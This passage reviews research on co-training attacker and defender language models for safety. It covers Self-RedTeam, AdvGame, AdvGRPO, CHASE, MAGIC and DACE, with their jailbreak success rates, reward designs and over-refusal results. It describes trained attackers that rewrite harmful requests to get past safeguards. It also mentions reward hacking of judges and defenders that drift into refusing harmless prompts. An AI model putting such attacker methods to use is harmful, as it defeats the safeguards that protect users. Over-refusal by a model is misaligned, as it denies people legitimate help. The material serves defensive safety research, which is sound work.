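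Training the attacker made a large difference on Mistral-7B. Plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 56.25% of the time against the original model, 31.25% after training against a fixed attacker, and 11.25% after training against an attacker that learned too. However, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused also rose, from 20.0% to 31.6% with the fixed attacker and 40.9% with the learning one. Part of the extra safety was therefore general caution, which isn't surprising because the method trained only on harmlessness data. On Llama-3-8B, which already refused most harmful requests, attack success fell from 7.5% to 6.25% whether or not the attacker learned.

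Another drawback of fixed answers is that the score depends on the probabilities of two stored texts, and the defender may never write either of them. In some of Menezes and colleagues' DPO runs, those probabilities moved as intended but the model's own answers stayed the same. Mistral's answers did change here, but the method provides no way to detect when answers don't change.

### AdvGame: two models and two goals

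*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, in which both models write their own text afresh. The method starts from plain harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, similar to those Self-RedTeam uses, and appeared at the same conference. The attacker rewrites one of these *seed* prompts without changing its intent, and the defender answers the rewritten version without seeing the seed.

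The defender should comply when the seed is harmless and *deflect* when it is harmful, by engaging with the user and offering safe related information without the dangerous details. Under the judge's published instructions, a flat refusal scores about 3 to 5 out of 10 and a good deflection scores 8 to 10. This scoring is closer to OpenAI's safe completions than to Self-RedTeam's reward.

Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame trains two separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when instructed to must be unsafe as a defender, however well it behaves in that role. They also expect the two roles to interfere when they share weights, because updates for one role would affect the other and teach the attacker to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks from the start, so they used a version without its refusal behaviour as the attacker. This would have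 been impossible with shared weights, since the defender would have lost its refusals as well. They did not run AdvGame with shared weights, however, so they have not measured whether sharing does harm.

#### Why the game is not zero-sum

The other major change was to the attacker's reward. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. Paulus and colleagues point out that gibberish is a bad answer to any prompt, so an attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing it. That would teach the defender nothing about harmful requests. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one.

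The invented scores below show the difference for a harmful seed, with a judge that scores deflection and compliance from 0 to 10.

| Defender's answer | Defender's score (deflection) | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the zero-sum rule, a harmful answer and gibberish are equally good for the attacker. In AdvGame only the harmful answer is worth pursuing.

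The objection is strongest for a judge that scores quality. Self-RedTeam's classifier assigns labels instead. If it labelled a gibberish response to a harmful prompt as safe but not a refusal, the attacker would get 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer. The attacker would still have an incentive to elicit gibberish, but a weaker one. None of the ablations runs AdvGame with a zero-sum reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

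#### Judging answers side by side

A *pointwise* judge scores a single answer, while a *pairwise* judge picks the better of two. Paulus and colleagues prefer pairwise judges because language models give inconsistent absolute scores, and nobody can check a safety score against a true value. A model in training can exploit those inconsistencies.

Suppose two answers deserve scores of 7 and 6, and a judge scores each separately, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the worse answer scores higher 24% of the time. When the judge reads both answers together, any error that affects them equally, such as unusual leniency on that topic, cancels out. In AdvGame's published example, the judge gives each answer a score, but it scores them together, and training uses only which score is higher.

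### The two losses

Both players minimise the DPO loss, each on its own pairs. The defender's is the ordinary loss, applied to a prompt that the attacker wrote. With ρ for the attacker and s for the seed prompt, the attacker's is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(x_w|s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x_w|s)} - \beta \log \frac{\rho(x_l|s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x_l|s)}\right)\right]$$

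The attacker's loss compares two prompts, x_w and x_l, and conditions on the seed where standard DPO conditions on the prompt. The attacker is also told whether the seed is harmful. Each player has its own reference model, and beta is 0.1 for both. The losses imply a KL penalty that keeps the attacker's text readable, so the defender trains mostly against natural language.

The attacker's loss involves an approximation that the defender's doesn't. An attack's value is the average over all the answers it might draw, but each verdict rests on a single answer. Suppose an erratic attack draws an answer worth 4 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise, while a steady attack always draws an answer worth 1. The averages are 2 and 1, so under Bradley–Terry the erratic attack should win 73% of the time. In individual comparisons, it wins 95% of the time when it draws the 4 and 27% when it draws the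 0, or 61% overall. Training on these verdicts therefore undervalues attacks that work only occasionally, which are among those a developer would most like to find.

Paulus and colleagues show that the idealised game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The defender's equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on the attacker, because the best response to a prompt is the same however often the prompt comes up. The attacker matters in practice because a neural network can train on only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the attacker determines which ones.

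The equilibrium also assumes that the defender knows the seed. If a harmful seed and a harmless one can both lead to the same ambiguous prompt, this defender would deflect for the harmful seed and comply for the harmless one. The real defender sees only the prompt and must use one policy for both, so some unsafe answers or needless refusals are unavoidable.

### One training step

A step of AdvGame goes as follows:

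1. Draw a batch of seed prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
2. Have the attacker write two rewritten prompts for each seed.
3. Ask the judge whether each rewritten prompt keeps the seed's intent.
4. Have the defender write two answers to each prompt that passes.
5. Ask the judge which of the two answers is better, by deflection if the seed is harmful and by compliance if it is harmless.
6. Take the better answer to each prompt and ask the judge which of the two prompts did more for the attacker, by the opposite criterion.
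7. Update the defender on its pairs of answers and the attacker on its pair of prompts.

If only one of the two prompts keeps the seed's intent, that prompt wins automatically. If neither does, the step skips that seed. A seed can yield two pairs for the defender and one for the attacker, which takes two attacks, four answers and five calls to the judge.

Because step 6 uses the defender's better answer, the attacker trains against a slightly improved opponent, close to the defender after its update. This gave slightly better results than using an ordinary answer.

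Both answers in each pair come from the same model, so as the defender improves, more of its pairs will consist of two good deflections. This could be a problem, because Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals made refusal less likely. AdvGame did not show the same collapse, probably because it samples new answers at every step, so if compliant answers became more common, they would appear in the pairs and lose the comparison.

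### Sampling from a moving average

The models that write the texts in steps 2 and 4 are not quite the ones in training. Each player keeps a second copy of its weights, an *exponential moving average*, and updates the copy after every step:

$$\pi^{\text{avg}}_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\pi^{\text{avg}}_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\pi$$

The averaged copies write the prompts and answers, and they are also the finished models at the end of training.

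The averaging comes from equilibrium-finding methods in which each player responds to a blend of its opponent's current and reference models. Computing that blend exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, and the moving average approximates it with much less computation. Averaging also reduces the risk that a player overfits to its opponent's latest change, as in the example where the attacker and defender cycle between two attacks. DPO can learn from text that another model wrote, so it tolerates the small mismatch between the averaged copy and the model in training.

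The amount of averaging is ambiguous. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95, and under their formula the newest weights would make up 95% of the copy, so it would hardly lag. But they also call γ a decay rate, which normally means the share kept from the old average. In that case, a version's influence would halve about every 14 steps. The slower average seems more plausible, given how much worse the results were without averaging.

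### AdvGame's results

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as defenders, with judges of 32 and 70 billion parameters respectively. Each run used 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, eight for generating text and eight for training, and stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, for a maximum of 768 GPU-hours.

The first four rows of the table give attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o. DAN is a collection of prompts that real users wrote to get round safety training, and WildGuardTest comes from the developers of the WildGuard classifier. The next two rows show the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult everyday requests, and higher scores are better.

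| Test | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
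| Harmless XSTest answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on every test and lost only a few points of compliance. Its Arena-Hard score improved even though it has no SFT on general examples, which Self-RedTeam needed to preserve its conversational ability. AdvGame may have preserved this ability by rewarding the more helpful of two answers to harmless prompts. However, Qwen's score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

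The comparison with Self-RedTeam on Llama is less reliable. In Self-RedTeam's published results, Llama still answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The copy that Paulus and colleagues trained from the public code answered only 72.8% and became much worse at everyday requests. Their copy seems closer to what Self-RedTeam produces without its SFT stage, and a better-tuned copy would probably have been less safe and more helpful.

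AdvGame also did little to protect Llama against DAN prompts. Attack success fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, compared with a 26-point drop on Qwen. Three other published defences for a very similar Llama model reduced DAN attack success to 1% or less, but all three scored far lower on Arena-Hard, and one answered only 11.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Still, a developer who expected DAN prompts would have good reason to avoid the AdvGame model.

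The other weak result is the 29-point fall in compliance on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, even though compliance on XSTest rose. The XSTest prompts contain alarming words, while the WildJailbreak ones are harmless requests in the style of an attack. Paulus and colleagues attribute the fall to the Llama attacker, which they consider weaker than the Qwen one and less able to write harmless prompts that lead the defender to deflect. A defender that rarely sees such prompts in training will learn to treat their style as a sign of harm. They note that adding varied examples to the training data is a known remedy, but they left it out to isolate the effect of the game. Pairing the Llama defender with the Qwen attacker would be an easy way to test their explanation, but the experiments don't include that run.

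#### Attackers that adapt

Fixed test prompts can make a defender look safer than it is, so Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attackers directly against each model, using HarmBench's requests. Two of them write readable prompts and revise them in response to the model. Their success rates on Qwen fell from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0% after AdvGame training, and to 37.2% and 40.3% after Self-RedTeam training. The third attacker has access to the model's weights and produces unreadable text. Its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3% with AdvGame and 23.4% with Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam was therefore limited to readable attacks, as its developers intended.

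The trained attacker is useful by itself. With ten attempts per request, the Qwen attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and 11.3% against the AdvGame defender. Its success rate against the original model was between those of the other automated attackers, though it used no search or revision. Paulus and colleagues recommend restricting trained attackers to controlled settings and authorised testing. Because the attacker and defender are separate models, a developer can release the defender and withhold the attacker.

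### Which parts of AdvGame matter

The ablations on Qwen changed one part of the method at a time. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, DPO loss | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| IPO loss instead of DPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
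| Pointwise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Of the changes that made AdvGame worse, stopping the attacker from getting better at attacking had the smallest effect. This fixed attacker still rewrites every seed prompt, but it learns only to produce the right format. Training against it cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 16.6%. Letting the attacker improve cut that by a further 8 points, but made a difference of only 0.4 points on HarmBench. Most of AdvGame's safety gain on these tests therefore came from practising on freshly rewritten prompts with a good judge, and only a small part came from an attacker that adapts. This is consistent with the doubt about Self-RedTeam, whose defender-only baseline may never have trained on adversarial prompts.

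The choice of judge mattered more, as attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8% with the pointwise judge, even though the training reward curves looked better than those of the full method. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the training reward, and Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking there too. Curves from different judges aren't strictly comparable, but a developer choosing a judge by its training reward would have picked the wrong one.

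The moving average had the largest effect. Without it, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5%, worse than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%. The table has one figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs, so small differences, such as the one between DPO and IPO, may be noise.

### Instability with GRPO

AdvGame's GRPO version keeps the two separate models and the swapped goals, but each player trains directly on a score from a pointwise judge. Paulus and colleagues found that this version fluctuated sharply during training on Qwen and that the defender's reward declined on validation prompts, while the DPO and IPO versions stayed stable. They take this to suggest that preference optimisation with a pairwise judge is important for safety training.

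DPO's advantage over GRPO, however, seems to come from the pairwise judge and the moving average at least as much as from the DPO loss itself. In the ablations, DPO with a pointwise judge had an attack success rate of 30.8% on WildJailbreak, worse than the 22.3% for GRPO with the same kind of judge. The two were about level on HarmBench, and DPO was better on DAN. Without the moving average, DPO did much worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak, even though GRPO also samples from its latest model.

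GRPO became safer but less useful with a pairwise judge, whose verdicts the researchers converted back into scores. Sampling from the moving average, which steadies DPO, made GRPO far less safe, with attack success on WildJailbreak rising from 22.3% to 55.6%. GRPO estimates how to improve the current model from that model's own answers, so answers from an older copy distort that estimate.

On Llama, the GRPO version had the lowest attack success rates of any version on most of the tests, including 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, where the DPO version had failed. But it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7. The model had learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack, the same drift into refusal that affects ordinary GRPO safety training. Its low attack success rates are therefore weak evidence that GRPO handles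 harmful requests better.

Paulus and colleagues expect that a better hyperparameter search and a better reward could improve GRPO in co-training, and they do not claim that it must fail there. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has since reported effective co-training with GRPO.

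## GRPO co-training and how the three approaches compare

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for co-training, but did not rule out that more tuning or a better reward would fix it. In June 2026, Microsoft researchers tested that possibility with AdvGRPO, the system described in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their runs were stable, and the defenders became much safer with almost no loss of general ability. AdvGRPO is hard to compare with Self-RedTeam, which uses a PPO-style method, and AdvGame, which uses DPO, because the published scores come from different judges.

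### How AdvGRPO works

AdvGRPO trains two separate models, as AdvGame does. Half of the defender's training prompts are harmful requests that the attacker has rewritten, and the other half are harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 judges the answers. For a harmful request, it rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer does what was asked (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). These ratings give an attack score:

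$$A = \frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}$$

On harmful prompts, the defender's reward is 1 − A. A refusal has a = 0 and earns 1, while a harmful answer rated 9, 8 and 9 earns about 0.24. A safe but detailed partial answer rated 5, 0 and 8 earns 0.8. A plain refusal therefore earns more than a useful safe answer, as it does in Self-RedTeam. On harmless prompts, the reward is a × d / 100, so a refusal earns 0.

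The attacker has two rewards, A and a measure of whether its prompt is coherent and keeps the original goal. Ordinary GRPO would add the two and normalise the total, so the reward that varies more can dominate. AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and normalises again across the batch. The invented example below gives the attack score a weight of 1 and prompt quality a weight of 0.5.

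| Prompt | Attack score | Prompt quality | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.06 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.94 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.06 | −1.34 |

Adding the rewards before normalising nearly erases the difference in quality between prompts 1 and 2. Normalising each reward first preserves the difference, even if it is only noise in the judge's ratings. Each prompt is either harmful or harmless, so each of the defender's groups has only one reward, and separate normalisation changes little for the defender directly. Any benefit must come mostly through a better attacker.

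The attacker also trains alone for 200 steps before co-training begins. Without this head start, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new attacks. Almost every answer in a group is then safe, so GRPO has little to compare. During co-training, each model trains for 10 steps while the other stays frozen.

In both models, training changes only small add-on weights called adapters. The runs used four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 16 newer H200s for AdvGame, although the judge, GPT-4.1, ran on other hardware.

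### The ablation over three seeds

The researchers removed each of the three features in turn and trained every version three times with different random seeds, for 300 steps per run. The table gives averages with standard deviations. All columns except the last are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
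| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% | 95.6 ± 1.8% |
| Rewards added first | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% | 96.8 ± 2.1% |
| Models swap every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% | 96.3 ± 1.0% |
| No pre-trained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% | 96.9 ± 1.0% |

*Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that separate normalisation and the pre-trained attacker are especially important for safety. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. Without the pre-trained attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak was 10.3 points higher, but results varied so much between runs of that version that the standard error of the difference is also about 10 points. The third row doesn't test alternation itself, because the two models still take turns.

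All versions trained stably and stayed helpful, so none of the three features can explain why AdvGRPO avoided the instability in AdvGame's GRPO runs. The reason is more likely something the ablation left in place, such as the stronger judge or the use of adapters.

### Three methods on Qwen2.5-7B

All three methods have results for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. The AdvGRPO paper lists its own scores beside Self-RedTeam and AdvGame scores copied from the AdvGame paper. The table below also includes each paper's score for the untrained model. The first four rows are attack success rates, the next two show the share of harmless prompts answered, and the last two measure general knowledge and instruction following.

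| Test | Untrained (AdvGame's paper) | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Untrained (AdvGRPO's paper) | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
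| Harmless WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

AdvGRPO and AdvGame both caused little or no extra over-refusal. The untrained model answered 95.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts in the AdvGRPO paper, and the trained models answered 95.6% or 93.6%. In the AdvGame paper, the share fell from 82.4% to 81.2%. The untrained model's scores already differed by 13.2 points between the two papers, so AdvGRPO's apparent lead comes almost entirely from the scoring.

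AdvGame and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker also seem to tie on HarmBench at 4.7%. AdvGame started at 31.6%, a relative reduction of 85%, and AdvGRPO started at 18.8%, a relative reduction of 75%.

AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak is more convincing. Training cut its attack success rate by 88% relative to the untrained model, compared with 63% and 75% for the two AdvGRPO defenders. On DAN, the reductions were 72% for AdvGame and 35% and 39% for AdvGRPO. Comparing relative reductions only roughly corrects for differences in how strict the judges are, because a judge can be strict about one kind of answer and lenient about another.

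General ability barely separates AdvGame from AdvGRPO, since both stayed within 2 points of their own untrained scores. Self-RedTeam lost 3.5 points on IFBench.

AdvGRPO's defender was safer when trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker than against the 7-billion one, which the researchers attribute to the stronger opponent. Each result comes from a single run, and the 10.5-point gap on WildJailbreak is not much larger than chance could produce. The safer defender answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%. AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests, so the defender is never trained on harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both train on such prompts.

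### One untrained model, four sets of scores

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a fourth co-training paper, scored the same untrained model with a different judge, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues scored most of Self-RedTeam's tests with WildGuard, and Paulus and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess harm rather than refusal. AdvGRPO used the classifier that each benchmark recommends.

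| Paper | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 94.8% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 82.4% |
| AdvGRPO | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% | 70.1% | 32.7% | 36.5% | 94.0% |

These differences of up to 18 points involve no training. The judge is the most obvious cause, but prompt selection and generation settings could also contribute. HarmBench, for instance, contains both plain and adversarial requests.

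On WildJailbreak and XSTest, AdvGRPO's score for the untrained model is close to the one in Self-RedTeam's own paper, so that paper's results are a better match for AdvGRPO's than those copied from AdvGame's paper. After training with Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues reported 48.9% attack success on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1% in AdvGame's paper. Their model answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 82.8%. With Liu and colleagues' figures, AdvGRPO's lead over Self-RedTeam grows on WildJailbreak and disappears on XSTest.

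Relative changes sometimes agree across papers much better than raw scores do. Self-RedTeam cut WildJailbreak attack success by 43% in its own paper, 41% in AdvGame's and 37% in MAGIC's. On DAN, however, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, while the other two teams tested released Self-RedTeam models and found almost no change (36.3% to 36.3%, and 32.7% to 32.3%). Differences in how strictly the judges score do not easily explain that disagreement. Ranking AdvGame against AdvGRPO would require running both defenders on the same prompts with the same judge, which neither paper does.

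### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns nothing from attacks that always fail or always succeed. *CHASE* (2026) faced both problems because it trained its defender, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 800 plain harmful requests that the model already refused and about 800 rewritten ones that it had answered. The reward was 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, with higher rewards for reasoned refusals that redirected the user. After GRPO, the model refused 48% of the rewritten requests, up from none.

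The researchers then sampled many answers to each rewritten request, kept the best refusal, and used SFT to teach the model to refuse consistently. When the model never refused a request, another model wrote the refusal.

The defender was tested against five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. Its average StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer, fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Repeating the attack-and-defence cycle three times brought the reduction to 76.0%.

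Co-training made the defender much less helpful. The paper reports a false refusal rate of 0% on 100 ordinary instructions, but the defender answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It answered 96% of XSTest's questions about public figures but only 8% of those set in games or fiction, which resembled the attacker's prompts. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

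*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness of GRPO by changing how much each attack counts. The defender is an agent that uses tools, and the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. The defender tries each task several times, and each attempt earns +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

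Under this reward, the attacker does best with a task on which the defender always scores −2, but then the defender's advantages are all zero and it learns nothing. A task with two scores of +2 and two of −2 is worth less to the attacker and much more to the defender. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by how much the defender's scores vary:

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar{\sigma}|}$$

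Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on task i, σ̄ is the average over tasks from the same starting point, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ at 0.5 and standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weights multiply the advantages of both players.

### What an adapting attacker adds

*AgentSafeEvo* also separates the effect of fresh attacks from the effect of an attacker that learns. In the "fixed attacker" version, the attacker still writes new tasks throughout training, but its weights don't change. The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen3-8B. The first two rows are attack success rates, and the last two are scores on ordinary agent tasks.

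| Test | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker | Learning attacker and task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

Letting the attacker learn lowered attack success by about 8 points on the first test and 6 on the second. The standard deviation between runs was mostly below 1 point, so these gains are clearer than those in AdvGRPO's ablation. The defender also completed more tasks under attack on a third benchmark, AgentDojo (66.5%, up from 53.6%), so it didn't become safer by doing less.

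Weighting only the attacker's updates lowered attack success further on both safety tests, but made the defender worse at the ordinary tasks. Even with the full method, the final attacker succeeded against the final defender on 49.8% of held-out starting points, compared with 92.6% against the untrained model.

Wen and colleagues found a different pattern with a chat model. MAGIC first uses SFT to teach a separate attacker to rewrite prompts, then trains the attacker and defender in turn with GRPO. Qwen3Guard provides rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing only harmful prompts. An answer it labels "controversial" counts as harmful. The table compares versions of MAGIC on Qwen2.5-7B.

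| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without the SFT stage | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the model trained with the full MAGIC method than against the other three trained models, but it answered nearly as many harmless prompts as the untrained model. The defender trained without an attacker answered almost every XSTest prompt but refused half of the harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. MAGIC's learning attacker therefore mainly taught the defender to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar.

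MAGIC also has a stronger theoretical guarantee than Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues treat the game as sequential and require a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender's answer is the best one for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A best response gives probability only to answers with the highest reward, and a safe refusal always has a reward of at least 0, so at equilibrium the defender never gives an answer with a negative reward. This guarantee covers every sampled answer, whereas the reasoning behind Self-RedTeam's theorem bounds only the average reward.

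The KL penalty breaks this guarantee in practice. Under the shared objective, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give. For example, if the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, the reward is 2 for a refusal and −2 for a harmful answer, and beta is 1, then the best policy still gives the harmful answer 14% of the time. A smaller beta reduces that share but never brings it to zero.

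### Attacks that lose variety

An attacker can also stop being useful by repeating one approach that works. GRPO makes this worse because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an attacker's reference model uses one style of prompt 60% of the time and another 40%, and the styles succeed 90% and 80% of the time, respectively. With beta at 0.1, the best policy under the shared objective uses the first style 80% of the time. The standard deviation of these rewards is about 0.3, so dividing by it more than triples the gap between the two styles' average rewards and raises the first style's share to about 98%.

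The AdvGRPO researchers found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, whatever the request. One remedy, a bonus for less predictable wording, made the attacks slightly more varied but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second, which rebalances the updates to keep the wording unpredictable, changed neither variety nor success. Both remedies act on individual tokens, so the attacker could vary its phrasing without changing its approach.

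They suggest that the narrow attacks explain why their defender did poorly on DAN. The link is plausible but indirect, because they measured variety for an attacker trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, not a co-trained one, and Self-RedTeam's attacker kept its variety when its opponent was learning too. CHASE gives better evidence that the range of attacks affects the defender. When the researchers replaced their attacker's prompts with ones from a single published attack method and kept everything else the same, the StrongREJECT score fell by 28.6% instead of 43.2%.

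*DACE* (2026) measures the variety of attacks during co-training. It sorts them into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of prompt. In the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of the cells. The average success rate of MAGIC's attacker against four models it had not trained on also fell from 43.9% after 150 steps to 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker.

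DACE gives its attacker a bonus for filling cells that have few attacks. The bonus is the increase in entropy from a new attack, divided by the largest increase any attack could have produced. Entropy here measures how evenly the attacks so far are spread over the cells. A successful attack in the emptiest cell therefore earns the full bonus. The bonus is halved if an attack fails. DACE's attacker covered 88% of the cells, and its success rate against the four other models reached 67.7% at step 300 and was still rising.

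Attack variety increased less than coverage from MAGIC to DACE. DACE's attacker visited many more cells but still concentrated on a similar number. Converting the entropy into an effective number of cells gives about 32 for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. The two figures also rely on different labelling methods. DACE's attacker declares its own cell, which the researchers audited afterwards, while they had to classify MAGIC's attacks themselves.

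### Defenders that forget

As the attacker moves on, the defender may lose its resistance to attacks it had learned to handle. *DACE* defines this forgetting between step t₀ and a later step t as

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

where H is the set of attacks that worked at step t₀ and ASR is an attack's success rate at a given step. This definition misses an important case. If an attack works 90% of the time, then 10% after the defender adapts, and later 90% again, F between the first and last steps is zero, although the defender has plainly forgotten what it learned.

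DACE's remedy is to keep successful attacks in a pool and mix some into the defender's later training. For each attack, it records s successes and f failures and estimates the chance that it still works:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

A new attack starts with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 0.67. If it fails once, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the attack stays in the pool. After a second failure the estimate is 0.4, and the attack leaves the pool because its estimate is below 0.45 and based on more than two results. All counts shrink by 10% at the start of each round, so older results count for less over time. To choose attacks for training, DACE draws a random value for each attack from the range of success rates that its record makes plausible, then picks the attack with the highest value. This favours attacks that probably still work, but it also retests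 uncertain ones.

When the researchers tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.88%. The table compares the finished defender with others on Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3Guard judged the results in every row except the last.

| Test | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
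| DAN attack success | 32.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Harmless XSTest answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
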